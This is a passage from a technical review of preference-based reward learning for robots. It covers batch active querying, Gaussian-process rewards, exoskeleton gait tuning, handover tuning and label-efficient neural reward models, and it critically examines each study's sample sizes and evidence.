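The other complaint about DemPref was how long people waited for each question. When a robot designs each pair from scratch, it has to optimise two complete motions and redraw its samples after every answer. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, an extended version of the 2018 paper, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) found that this took 36 to 146 seconds per question, depending on the task. For the simulated Fetch, the method couldn't produce questions in a reasonable time. Choosing ten questions together cut the average to about three seconds each.

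The ten most informative questions may be ten versions of the same question. The program first generates 500,000 random pairs and keeps the 200 with the highest information gain. There are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten of these, so it can't check every combination. One shortcut, successive elimination, finds the two most similar questions, deletes the less informative one and repeats until ten remain.

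Another shortcut scores a batch of questions with a determinant, which is higher when the questions are informative and lower when they are similar. If two questions each have an informativeness of 1 and their similarity is s, the score is 1 − s², which is 0.19 when s is 0.9 and 0.99 when s is 0.1. The program builds the batch by repeatedly adding the question that raises the score most. With simulated people who never made mistakes, this method learned best in four of five tasks, and successive elimination did best in the fifth, the lunar lander.

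Asking questions in batches can require more of them, because the robot can't use the answer to one question when choosing the next in the same batch. Bıyık and Sadigh's theoretical guarantee for the original version assumes the worst case, in which only one question in each batch removes any volume, so batches of ten could require up to ten times as many questions. The time measurements also somewhat favor the new methods, which picked from a ready-made pool while the older method designed its trajectories from scratch. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the comparison.

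Ten people then each answered 150 questions about a simulated driving task and 150 about a simulated tossing task. This study used successive elimination with the older volume-removal criterion. Biyik and colleagues reported that the learned driving looked safe and sensible after 70 answers, and that the tossing looked reasonable after 100. These are impressions rather than measurements, because the study had no competing method and no blind rating.

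The learned rewards reflected differences between people. In the tossing task, some participants aimed for the near basket and others for the far one. Eight of the ten drivers had similar preferences. Of the remaining two, one would rather hit the other car than leave the road, and one regarded some collisions as near misses and accepted them to keep up speed.

| Study | People | Comparisons per person | What ran on a real arm |
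|---|---:|---|---|
| DemPref | 15 | 15, after one demonstration | Policies trained in simulation |
| Information gain, driving and tossing | 15 | 30 per task | Nothing |
| Information gain, Fetch | 12 | 30 | The motions that people compared |
| Batches | 10 | 150 per task | Nothing |

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

All of these methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which rules out some simple preferences. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm playing a kind of mini-golf with eight targets of different value. Two features, the speed and the angle of the shot, are enough to describe where the ball goes. But a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily with the angle, so the best shot always lies at one end of the range, even if the person prefers a target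 in the middle. A designer could add the distance to each target as a separate feature, but that would mean more weights to learn.

They instead use a Gaussian process, the kind of model Kupcsik and colleagues had used for handovers, which lets the reward rise and fall freely as the features change. The program fixes the reward at zero for one arbitrary point, updates the model after each answer and chooses the next pair by information gain. This takes more computation than using a weighted sum, because the robot has to consider many possible reward curves instead of lists of weights.

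People taught the robot arm their preferences by comparing pairs of shots. Bıyık and colleagues report that the method needed less data than the alternatives they tried, in simulation and in the user study. The method still relied on features the researchers had picked, and it assumed there were only a few.

### When a feature is missing

Few of these experiments could have revealed that the robot lacked a feature people cared about. The simulated people based their answers on the same features the robot used. In the information-gain study, participants first ranked the robot's features by importance. This was meant to keep their answers consistent, but it also steered them towards what the robot could measure.

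In a later test with simulated people and a Franka arm, a version of DemPref without that safeguard got worse as comparisons were added.

More answers can do harm. Suppose a person wants a robot to carry a cup low and level, and scores each path as −(height + tilt), but the robot measures only height. In the training scene, the low path has a height of 1 and a tilt of 3, for a score of −4. The high path has a height of 2 and a tilt of 1, for a score of −3. The person will pick the high path 73% of the time, so the robot will wrongly conclude that the person likes the arm high.

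Repeating such questions makes the robot more certain of the wrong weights. Later, when both paths keep the cup level, it takes the high one even though the person wanted the low one. Choosing questions by information gain does not prevent this, because the robot calculates the gain with a model that leaves out tilt. The stopping rule could even end the questions early, since the robot's uncertainty has gone down.

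Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added feature queries, which ask the person which feature mattered most in their choice. The robot learns more from each comparison and can separate two features that usually change together. However, the person chooses from the robot's list of features, so a feature query can't reveal that tilt matters if tilt isn't on the list.

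In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues had people teach the missing feature directly. The person guides the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from a tilted cup to a level one. A neural network learns from several such movements how the feature depends on the robot's state, and the robot then adds the feature to its reward. The team tested the method on a physical arm but ran its user study in simulation. The person has to know which feature the robot is missing and be able to demonstrate it separately from the others.

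Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, did not use a list of features. They trained neural reward models on all three kinds of feedback by comparing each human input with nearby alternatives. For example, a demonstrated or corrected motion should score higher than slightly altered versions of it. Such a network can in principle learn that tilt matters if its inputs reveal the cup's angle. But it has far more parameters to fit than a handful of weights. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues had chosen a Gaussian process partly because they expected that, with so many parameters, well-chosen questions would no longer reduce the number of questions needed.

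## Fitting assistive robots to the people they help, 2019–2026

A lower-body exoskeleton is a motorised frame that moves or supports the wearer's legs. Engineers can describe much of its gait with a few settings, such as step length and step duration. A preference model can score those settings directly, so it needs no hand-picked reward features. The wearer judges each gait by walking in it and can feel things that a video doesn't show. Comparing gaits this way is slow, however, and bad ones are uncomfortable.

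### Finding a comfortable step length

In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) tuned Atalante, Wandercraft's exoskeleton for people with impaired leg movement, which has 12 motorised joints. Researchers often tune exoskeletons to reduce the wearer's energy use, but Atalante's motors power the walking, and the team found that energy measurements did not indicate which gaits people liked.

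Their algorithm, CoSpar, selects from a library of precomputed gaits. For step length, the library held 15 gaits, evenly spaced from 8 to 18 centimetres. Each gait has an unknown utility, which measures how much the wearer likes it. To estimate these utilities from the wearer's comparisons, CoSpar uses a Gaussian process and the same normal-curve formula that Kupcsik and colleagues had used for handovers.

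At the start of each round, the program draws one utility curve at random from its current distribution, in which curves that fit the earlier answers better are more likely. It selects the gait at the peak of that curve. The wearer walks until ready to judge, then says whether this gait was better or worse than the previous one, or expresses no preference. The wearer can also ask for a step that is longer or shorter by 10% or 20% of the range. The program records the requested gait as preferred to the one just tried, although the wearer has not felt it yet. It uses both kinds of answer to update the distribution.

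Thompson sampling, which draws a random utility curve, lets the program occasionally try gaits it is uncertain about. Suppose it estimates the utility of a 13-centimetre step at 1.0, give or take 0.2, and that of an untested 17-centimetre step at 0.2, give or take 1.0. If the two estimates are independent, the untested step has the higher utility in about 22% of draws. As answers accumulate and the uncertainty shrinks, the program proposes disliked gaits less often. A program that maximised information gain might keep proposing unpleasant gaits as long as the answers were informative, which is a greater problem when the person has to walk in them.

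Three able-bodied people each completed 20 trials, giving at most 19 comparisons between consecutive gaits. Each person then walked, in random order, with the step lengths to which the model had assigned its highest, average and lowest utility, and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three rankings matched the model's. Three gaits can be ordered in six ways, so the probability of three matches by chance is 1 in 216. But the step lengths covered the full range of the model's utility scale, so the test could not show whether the top gait was better than its close neighbours. One of the three people repeated the procedure with two pairs of settings, and the rankings matched again.

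### Searching six settings at once

CoSpar updates its estimate for every possible gait after each answer, which becomes inconvenient with four settings and impractical with five. Six settings with ten values each make a million gaits. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, solved this by searching along one line at a time.

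The LineCoSpar algorithm takes the gait it currently rates highest and draws a line through it in a random direction. Moving along the line might lengthen the step, shorten its duration and tilt the pelvis at once. It searches only the gaits on this line and those the wearer has already tried or suggested. With m points on the line, round t involves at most m + 2(t − 1) gaits, which is 68 in round 30 for a ten-point line. Each round uses a new line, so the search can gradually reach any combination of gait settings.

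Six able-bodied volunteers, none of whom had used an exoskeleton before, tuned the length, duration, width and height of their steps and the roll and pitch of the pelvis. Each completed 30 trials in about an hour, after an hour of setup. The researchers then started a validation phase without telling the wearers, and each person compared the predicted best gait with four random ones.

Four of the six people preferred the predicted gait to a random one in all four comparisons, one did so in three, and one did so only once, so 20 of 24 answers favoured the model. Four comparisons are weak evidence about any one wearer, though, because a person answering at random would match all four predictions one time in 16. The hour of tuning had probably failed for the person who preferred the random gait three times. Random gaits are also easy to beat, and the validation included no gait chosen by a therapist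 or by the wearers.

Tucker and colleagues then looked for a common reason behind the choices. In a statically stable gait, the wearer stays balanced over the feet throughout, while a dynamically stable gait relies on motion to keep the wearer from falling. A measure that favours dynamic gaits predicted every answer from two of the wearers but only 12.5% of the answers from another, whose answers were all predicted by a measure that favours static gaits. Tucker and colleagues conclude that probably no single measure captures everyone's preferences. They overstate the case in saying that the dynamic measure fits the other five wearers, because it predicted only 50% of the answers from one of them and 37.5% from another.

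### Letting wearers adjust the exoskeleton themselves

Wearers can also search for a comfortable setting without an algorithm choosing the candidates. In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) measured how consistently people could find their preferred setting while walking with an exoskeleton on each ankle, and examined whether the preference changed with walking speed and exposure to the device. According to Exoskeleton Report's *Letting exoskeleton users choose their own settings dynamic walking 2020* (2022), 24 people took part.

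In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that people in the ankle experiments reliably identified the assistance they preferred. They adjusted the size and timing of the peak torque without seeing the values. Experts commonly use height and weight to tune such devices, but Robohub's *Exoskeletons with personalize your own settings* reports that neither affected the settings people preferred. A program therefore could not replace the tuning session with height and weight measurements.

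The University of Michigan (2022) left the effect of these preferences on energy use and muscle activity to later studies. Schäfer and colleagues studied energy use with a hip exoskeleton worn by 11 people without walking impairments. The wearers used a thumbstick remote to adjust four timings, which set when the motors switched between pulling the thigh forward and back and when each pull peaked. They found a setting they liked in 10.9 minutes on average, spending about 19 seconds on each candidate. Half of them tried more than 30 settings, and one tried 111. In 97.5% of cases they changed only one timing, so they could easily have missed combinations that work only when two timings change together.

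Walking with the chosen settings took 16.6% less energy than walking with the exoskeleton on but exerting no torque. Allowing for the device's weight, Schäfer and colleagues estimate a 13.1% saving compared with not wearing it. Neither figure isolates the benefit of personal tuning, because a standard profile might also have saved energy. Shifting the chosen timings by up to 8% of a stride did not significantly change energy use, but people's preferred timings differed by as much as 22.5% of a stride, more than any shift tested.

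The wearers also felt less in control of their own movements when walking with their preferred assistance than when walking without any. Their average score on a questionnaire about this fell from 0.80 out of 1 without assistance to 0.49 with it.

Direct adjustment becomes harder as the number of settings grows, and some users may not be able to operate a remote while walking. ASME's *Personalizing Assistance for Exoskeletons Matches User Need* describes a pairwise alternative from Rouse's laboratory. The program uses earlier data to select two assistance profiles, the wearer chooses one, and the program presents another for comparison. The earlier data could let a new user skip some of the first comparisons if that user resembles the previous ones.

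A series of better-or-worse answers can also lead away from a good setting. In *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, one person tried five controllers for an artificial ankle and foot in each round, for 23 seconds each, and rated each as better or worse than the one before. The program combined these answers into scores and used them to create the next five controllers. At the end, the person could try the optimised controller, a generic one and the starting one in any order and as often as they wanted, and they liked the starting one best. Without this final comparison, the session would have looked successful, though one case cannot show how often this happens.

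### Handing objects to someone who keeps walking

CoSpar has also tuned a robot arm. *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that passes an object to a person who walks by. Kupcsik and colleagues had approached this problem in 2016 without recordings of human handovers. Kim and colleagues recorded 1,000 handovers between people. The receiver walked straight to the giver in 900 of them and wandered or paused in the other 100.

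The robot's motion comes from these recordings. A camera tracks the receiver, and the program finds the stored walks most similar to the receiver's path so far. It then averages the givers' hand movements from those handovers, giving more weight to the closest matches. On held-out recordings, the predicted hand position was off by 55 millimetres on average, compared with 68 for a transformer trained to imitate the givers. For receivers who wandered or paused, the program's error rose only to 62 millimetres.

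Following this path rigidly would be unpleasant for a person who already has hold of the object. The arm therefore uses impedance control, which makes it respond as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target:

$$F=M\,\Delta\ddot x+B\,\Delta\dot x+K\,\Delta x$$

Here Δx is the gap between the target and actual positions of the robot's hand, and the dots mark the gaps in velocity and acceleration. K is the stiffness of the spring, B is the strength of the damper and M is a fixed inertia. With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, a gap of 10 centimetres produces a force of 10 newtons. A stiffer arm follows the target more closely but resists the receiver's hand more strongly.

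Preference learning set only four numbers: the arm's stiffness, its damping, how far ahead the robot aims in order to make up for delays, and how much force makes the gripper let go. These numbers depend on one another. For example, a softer arm lags further behind its target, so it may need to aim further ahead. CoSpar tuned all four together over 20 rounds and produced one set of values for everyone.

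Eight people in their twenties and thirties tested the system. They rated handovers on the move at 4.3 out of 5 for comfort, compared with 3.1 for handovers in a fixed area. Handovers on the move also took less time, averaging 3.2 seconds against 6.9, even after the researchers subtracted a two-second detection delay from the slower method. These results support letting the receiver keep walking, but they do not show that preference learning helped. In a separate test of preference learning, participants favoured the tuned settings over random ones from the same ranges in 29 of 40 answers.

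Kim and colleagues report this as statistically significant, but their test treated the 40 answers as independent when eight people had each answered five times. Random settings are also a weak baseline, since an engineer would normally adjust stiffness and release force by hand. The team acknowledges that a single solution ignores differences in height and walking speed.

Small samples are common in related work. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 on systems that combine a person's commands with a robot's own. Assistive robotics was the most common application, with 49 papers. Across all applications, 41 papers had fewer than two participants, and the median among the larger studies was 10.

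Results from eight young adults who can walk and grasp also provide little evidence about people who need physical help. Someone with a tremor might pull on the object before being ready to take its weight. Feeding, dressing and bathing are harder still, because the robot touches the body of a person who may be unable to move away. Experiments that simulate the person being fed or scratched cannot show how that contact feels.

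### What protected the participants

In the Atalante studies, most of the protection came before the first trial. An optimisation program computed each gait under physical constraints and required the walking motion to repeat stably after each foot hit the ground. The preference algorithm could only choose among these gaits, however strongly a wearer favoured something more extreme. The gaits varied within narrow ranges, such as a maximum step height of 6.5 to 7.5 centimetres. The wearers also decided when each walk ended, and in the six-setting study they started it too.

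Schäfer and colleagues fixed the peak torque at 12 newton-metres, about 17% of the hip's peak in normal walking. Wearers could change when the motors pushed but not how hard. This removed a possible danger, but it also meant the researchers could not learn whether people wanted stronger or weaker help.

Kim and colleagues limited their four settings to fixed ranges, with the release force between 5 and 20 on the controller's scale. The learned value was 7.1, near the lower limit. A low value lets the receiver take the object with a gentle pull, but if it is too low, the robot may drop the object, so a preference for an easy release favours a riskier setting. If people compare only a few handovers and nothing falls, their answers cannot be used to estimate how many drops would occur in a thousand handovers.

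Comfort and physical safety need separate measurements because they can diverge. In the stability analysis of Atalante's gaits, some wearers preferred gaits that were less statically stable. The Atalante studies recorded preferences, and the handover study recorded comfort and speed, but none of them reported a separate safety outcome, such as near-falls, dropped objects or peak contact force.

Able-bodied volunteers may also notice problems more readily than the intended users. A person with paraplegia may have little feeling in the legs and might not notice a strap pressing on the skin. Tucker and colleagues expected the preferences of people with paraplegia to differ from those of their volunteers and planned to study them next.

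### Learning while the person is busy

An exoskeleton wearer in an experiment can concentrate on judging the gait, but someone cooking or assembling furniture with a robot is busy with the task and may give less feedback as it goes on. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore used the person's actions, as well as their feedback, as evidence of their preferences. A robot arm passed ingredients to a person assembling a pizza, who might want the cheese on before the sauce, or no more than two ingredients on the table at a time.

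Explicit feedback came from two buttons, one for acceptable robot actions and one for unacceptable ones. Approval implies that the chosen action was better than the alternatives, while disapproval implies only that some other action would have been better. Implicit feedback came from what the person did. The method, called PIE, assumes that a person in state s chooses action a with probability

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta R(s,a')}}$$

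where R combines progress on the pizza with the person's preferences, and β measures how consistently the person picks the best action. The same preference weights apply to both partners. If the person adds the cheese first when both ingredients are within reach, the robot should bring the cheese first next time.

β determines how strongly a single action affects the program's estimate of a person's preferences. If two actions differ by one point of reward, a β of 1 predicts that the person will pick the worse one 27% of the time. A β of 10 predicts that choice only about once in 22,000 decisions, so a moment of distraction would count as strong evidence of an unusual preference. In simulation, assuming the wrong β generally increased the error in the learned weights.

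With 100 simulated people making ten pizzas each, the final error was 0.15 when both kinds of feedback were combined, compared with 0.25 for buttons alone and 0.24 for actions alone. The simulated people pressed a button after every robot action and always pressed the right one. The 21 real participants, most of them students, made three pizzas each and gave feedback when they chose to. Errors in their sessions were much larger, at 0.85 for the combination, 0.91 for actions alone and 1.01 for buttons alone. The overall difference between the three was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

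Candon and colleagues also estimated how often a robot using the learned weights would act against the person's preferences. The rate was 36% with both kinds of feedback, 47% with buttons alone and 33% with actions alone. Adding the buttons to the actions therefore did not help on this more practical measure. They advise caution about the results.

The researchers also fitted the weights after the sessions, so no participant worked with a robot that had adapted to them. Participants chose their preference from a prepared set, which gave the researchers a known answer to check against but excluded any preference the program had no feature for.

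### One policy for each user?

The exoskeleton results give some support to individual tuning. In the six-setting study, preferred step lengths ranged from 8.4 to 17.7 centimetres, almost the full range available. Part of this spread may be error, since it includes the gait of the person who mostly preferred random alternatives. A better test would have each person try another wearer's favourite gait without knowing whose it was. If people liked it as much as their own, individual tuning would add little.

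Personal tuning also takes time. At an hour of walking per person, tuning for a hundred users would take a hundred hours, plus setup. The amount of testing needed afterward depends on what the tuning changes. Atalante's program only selects from a library of gaits that engineers can test once for everyone, although a gait that suits one body may still cause problems for another. If each user receives a newly trained policy, every policy needs its own tests. Twenty runs for each of a hundred users would total 2,000, and twenty runs are still too few to estimate any one policy's success rate precisely.

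In *PRISM* (2026), Boix-Granell, San-Miguel and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations of a simulated arm picking up a cube and tossing it into a cupboard. A policy trained to imitate them succeeded 21.2% of the time, and reinforcement learning in 5,000 parallel simulations raised this to 98%. The user then asked in words for the arm to place the cube on a table instead, keeping it upright. A language model wrote reward functions for the new task and revised them, with one round of human comments after every five automatic revisions.

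After two such cycles, the policy succeeded 96.8% of the time. The process took four hours and required little human feedback. But the test covered only one task in simulation, and the "personal" preference was a new instruction with a clear criterion for success. It did not involve a user who finds one motion more comfortable than another and cannot explain why. The policy could also satisfy each new reward function in an unwanted way, so it needs just as much testing when a user wrote the request.

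A single policy for everyone is easier to train and test, but it tends to fit the majority's preferences. Suppose 40 people want a robot to move quickly, 20 want it to move slowly, and each answers ten comparisons. A shared reward model trained on all 600 answers rewards speed, so a third of the users get a robot that moves faster than they want. Training a separate model for each person could in principle fit everyone, but each model would have only ten answers to learn from, and two mistaken ones could reverse a weak preference.

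A compromise is to group people with similar preferences and train one policy for each group. In the example, the fast group would have 400 answers and the slow group 200, and engineers would test two policies instead of 60. The program can first learn a compact description of the motions from everyone's recordings, without using the answers, then assign people to groups and fit a reward model to each group's answers. In simulated locomotion, this approach has done better than both a single shared policy and individual policies when the answers were few and noisy.

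Those simulations leave out users with rare combinations of impairments, for whom grouping is riskiest. Such a user may not fit any group, but the program might still place them in the nearest one after a few comparisons. A new user also has to answer some questions before the program can choose a group, and until then the robot needs a default policy that is safe for everyone.

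## Neural reward models and their demand for labels, 2017–2024

The exoskeleton programs could learn from 20 or 30 trials because engineers had already reduced walking to a few settings. Engineers have no such short list of settings for a backflip, or for opening a drawer with an arm that can approach the handle from any direction. A neural network can learn a reward directly from joint angles, speeds and object positions, but it needs many more answers than a weighted sum of a few features does. Between 2017 and 2024, researchers looked for ways to reduce the number of answers needed. Nearly all of their robots were simulated, and computer programs gave most of the answers in place of people.

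### The 2017 loop

Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips while the reward model and the policy kept training. The first clips showed an untrained policy moving a simulated robot more or less at random, and later ones showed what the policy had learned since. If a person clicked "can't tell", the program discarded the pair.

The person has to keep answering because the policy keeps reaching situations that the earlier clips did not show. The person made a quarter of the comparisons on clips from the untrained policy and the rest at a decreasing rate during training. The program trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers and picked the pairs of clips for which their predictions differed most. This is a rough substitute for calculating information gain, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

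The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It learned to flip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. There was no reward function for backflips to score the result against, so the evidence is a video.

Eight standard tasks with known rewards allowed a firmer test, and with 700 labels the method came close to matching reinforcement learning on the true reward. Contractors labelled six of the tasks and one of the researchers labelled the other two. Depending on the task, human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as answers from a program that knew the true reward. Human answers did better on the task with Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because the contractors had been told to favour a robot that stood upright. But each human result comes from a single training run.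 The contractors also followed written rules, such as preferring the Hopper that moved further right and using height to break ties, so their answers show that people can apply a rule to short clips, which is easier than judging whether a handover feels right.

### Why labels and robot trials increased

A reward based on four features has four weights, while a network of the size Christiano and colleagues used, with two layers of 64 units, has about 5,600 if it receives 20 numbers as input. The network doesn't need a separate label for each weight, but it has to learn things that a designer used to supply. A feature such as "distance from the laptop" applies wherever the laptop stands, whereas a network that receives only coordinates has to learn from examples that ten centimetres to the left of the laptop is as risky as ten centimetres to the right.

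Christiano and colleagues estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work with hand-coded features. The time people spent labeling rose less than tenfold because they judged short clips instead of whole trajectories.

The number of robot trials was a bigger obstacle for hardware. Because the learned reward kept changing, the team chose reinforcement learning algorithms that cope well with such changes, but these algorithms learn from the current policy's movements and then discard the data. The team halved the rate of questions only after two million time steps. That is 14 to 56 hours of continuous movement, depending on the robot, which a simulator can run through quickly but a physical arm cannot.

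### Reusing the robot's own experience

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) uses an algorithm that can learn repeatedly from old movements. Each stored step carries the reward predicted when the robot made it. Suppose the reward model first gives 0.8 to hovering beside a drawer handle, but only 0.1 after more answers from the person. Training on the old recordings would still reward hovering at 0.8. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. This takes computing time but no further movement or answers. It assumes that the recordings contain whatever the person cares about, since a new reward model cannot penalise a spill that no sensor registered.

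PEBBLE also lets the robot explore before the first question, since two clips of random twitching give a person little to judge. During this phase the reward is

$$r(s)=\ln\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert$$

where s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th nearest state to s among those already stored. A state at distance 1 from that neighbour earns 0, and one at distance 0.1 earns −2.3, so the robot seeks out unfamiliar positions. That is harmless in a simulator, but on a real arm the same reward could favour pressing against the table.

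Lee and colleagues tested the method on six simulated manipulation tasks from Meta-World, with a simulated teacher answering every query. The method matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. They allowed 2,500 to 10,000 answers on four of the tasks and up to 50,000 on the other two, opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, a person would need 42 to 69 hours to give 50,000 answers.

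Lee and colleagues also answered queries themselves, and taught Hopper a backflip with 50 answers instead of 900. This is not a controlled comparison, because both teams judged the result from video and neither reported how few answers would have been enough. The drawer task took thousands of answers because the policy had to succeed reliably from random starting positions, while the backflip only had to look right. Manipulation also comes in stages, and nobody can judge where an arm should carry a block until it has learned to pick the block up.

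### Reusing earlier tasks

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained the reward model on other tasks first. Opening a window and opening a drawer both begin with reaching for a handle, so a model that has seen one needs fewer answers about the other. They looked for starting weights ψ that minimise

$$\sum_i L\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla L(\psi,D_i),\,D_i\big)$$

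where D_i holds the comparisons for earlier task i, L is the Bradley–Terry loss and α is a step size. The expression inside the brackets is the model after one small update on task i. The starting weights may fit none of the tasks well, but a few answers can move them to fit any of them. On a new task, the program returns to these weights after each batch of questions and refits them to all the answers so far. Continuing from the latest weights worked less well.

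On six new Meta-World tasks, Hejna and Sadigh used 200 answers each for closing a window and closing a door, 500 each for unlocking a door and pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping. Their method's success rate came close to 100% on almost all six. PEBBLE did about as well or worse with 20 times as many answers, and learned nothing useful with the same number. On three tasks, Hejna and Sadigh's method did nearly as well with half as many answers.

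The 20-fold reduction covers only answers about the new task. Pretraining used ten earlier tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in total. A program generated the comparisons from known rewards, using scripted controllers that could already do the tasks. The reduction therefore depends on having related, solved tasks on a robot with the same sensors and actions.

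People answered the queries in a smaller test with simulated robots. One expert trained policies for four tasks with 36 to 100 queries each, and three others familiar with robot learning repeated one of them, a simple reaching task with 48 queries. Pretraining beat PEBBLE on the reaching task for all four people. With the expert's answers, PEBBLE failed completely at closing a window but made real progress at closing a door, which the arm could slam shut. Pretraining hindered learning on the door task because it had led the reward model to favor reaching for the handle first.

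The expert also struggled with some questions because the pairs on which the reward models disagreed often looked identical. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip these pairs and, for the window and door tasks, chose half the pairs at random. In the reaching test, performance began to fall once a person's answers agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time.

The physical test used a Franka arm for two tasks, reaching an unseen goal with its hand and pushing a block to an unseen goal. A simulated teacher gave 200 answers for reaching and 2,000 for pushing. The policies learned in simulation and then ran on the arm, 16 times for each reaching goal and 8 times for each pushing goal.

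| Task and goal | Success threshold | Average final distance, pretrained reward | Average final distance, PEBBLE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reach, first goal | 2.5 cm | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
| Reach, second goal | 2.5 cm | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
| Push, first goal | 5 cm | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
| Push, second goal | 5 cm | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

Hejna and Sadigh report no success rates for the arm. All four average distances miss their thresholds for success, though individual runs may have succeeded, particularly in pushing, where the distances varied widely. Pretraining clearly helped, but the test doesn't show that the arm could do either task reliably. Hejna and Sadigh also suggest that human feedback could reduce the need for sensors, since nobody has to measure the reward, but their policy still needed the block's position, which two cameras read from a printed tag.

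### Learning from movements nobody labelled

Stored movements also show what happens after each action, even if nobody has judged them. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained part of the reward model to predict the next state from the current state and action. The network turns each state and action into a short list of numbers, and a simple final layer converts that list into a reward. Two different pushes that both close a drawer should get similar lists, so a person's judgment of one also informs the reward for the other.

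With a simulated teacher, the gain was large for walking robots. Metcalf and colleagues score a method by its reward over all of training, where 1 equals a policy trained on the true reward. With 50 answers, a two-legged walker scored 0.21 with PEBBLE and 0.66 with their method. They say that 50 answers with their method are as good as 500 without it. On this measure, that holds for a four-legged robot, which scored 0.65 with 50 answers while PEBBLE scored 0.56 with 500. It does not hold for the walker, because PEBBLE scored 0.74 with 500 answers.

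The method helped less with manipulation. For pressing a button, the score rose from 0.37 to 0.49 with 2,500 answers and did not improve with 10,000. One of the two versions failed completely on such tasks because successive states look so alike that the network could predict the next one by giving every state the same representation. The method needs varied movements with visible effects, and an arm makes few of these when it spends most of its time hovering near a button.

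### Training the policy without a reward model

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) dropped the reward model in *Contrastive Preference Learning* and questioned the assumption that people compare clips by total reward. If a reward counts only an open drawer, two clips in which the drawer stays shut both total zero, so the usual model predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either. But a person would probably choose the clip in which the arm moves towards the handle. Hejna and colleagues therefore assume that people judge regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available.

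In the type of reinforcement learning they use, the best policy π* satisfies

$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\ln\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

A*(s, a) is the advantage of the action, which is the regret with its sign reversed, and α sets how much randomness the policy keeps. The log-probability of an action can therefore replace its reward in the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{S_A}}{e^{S_A}+e^{S_B}},\qquad S=\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

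The discount factor γ gives later steps less weight. If the policy scores clip A at −2 and clip B at −3, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Training raises that chance by making the actions in the preferred clip more likely relative to those in the other clip.

But scores of −12 and −13 give the same 73%, so a policy could fit the answers while making both recorded motions very unlikely, and it would then do something that appears in neither clip. To discourage this, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected clip's score by a number below 1. With a factor of 0.5, the loss is about 1.0 for the earlier pair of scores and 5.5 for this one, so training favours policies that stay close to the recordings.

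Contrastive preference learning trains on existing recordings, without new robot trials. In the Meta-World tests, the recordings came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and a program labeled the comparisons using a policy that always succeeded. With 10,000 comparisons, contrastive preference learning did better on five of six tasks than a method that first learned a reward. When the policies worked from camera images, the two methods performed about equally on most tasks, but contrastive preference learning, the simpler method, trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5.

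Some of Hejna and colleagues' better results used an answer for every possible pair among 2,500 clips, or 3.1 million comparisons. Even a perfectly efficient sorting procedure would need about 24,600 error-free answers to rank the clips. The method also assumes that the researchers know how strongly a person discounts later events, which they admit would be difficult to communicate.

They also tried 100 or 500 human answers on simulated walking and hopping. Because there were so few answers, they first trained a separate model to predict the person's other answers. The results were mixed. The method scored 109 against 89 for the reward-based alternative on one hopping dataset, but 48 against 72 on one walking dataset.

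### What a label count leaves out

The counts from these studies depend heavily on who answered and what the robot already knew.

| Method and task | Labels per task | Who answered | Robot |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 2017 loop, standard tasks | 700 | Contractors, one researcher | Simulated |
| 2017 loop, backflip | 900 | Researchers | Simulated |
| PEBBLE, backflip | 50 | Researchers | Simulated |
| PEBBLE, manipulation | 2,500–50,000 | Simulated teacher | Simulated |
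| Pretrained reward, manipulation | 200–2,500 | Simulated teacher | Simulated |
| Pretrained reward, closing a window or door | 64–100 | One expert | Simulated |
| Pretrained reward, Franka | 200–2,000 | Simulated teacher | Trained in simulation, tested on a real arm |
| Dynamics-aware reward, manipulation | 2,500–10,000 | Simulated teacher | Simulated |
| Contrastive preference learning, manipulation | 10,000 or more | Simulated teacher | Simulated |

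No row combines human answers with a real robot.

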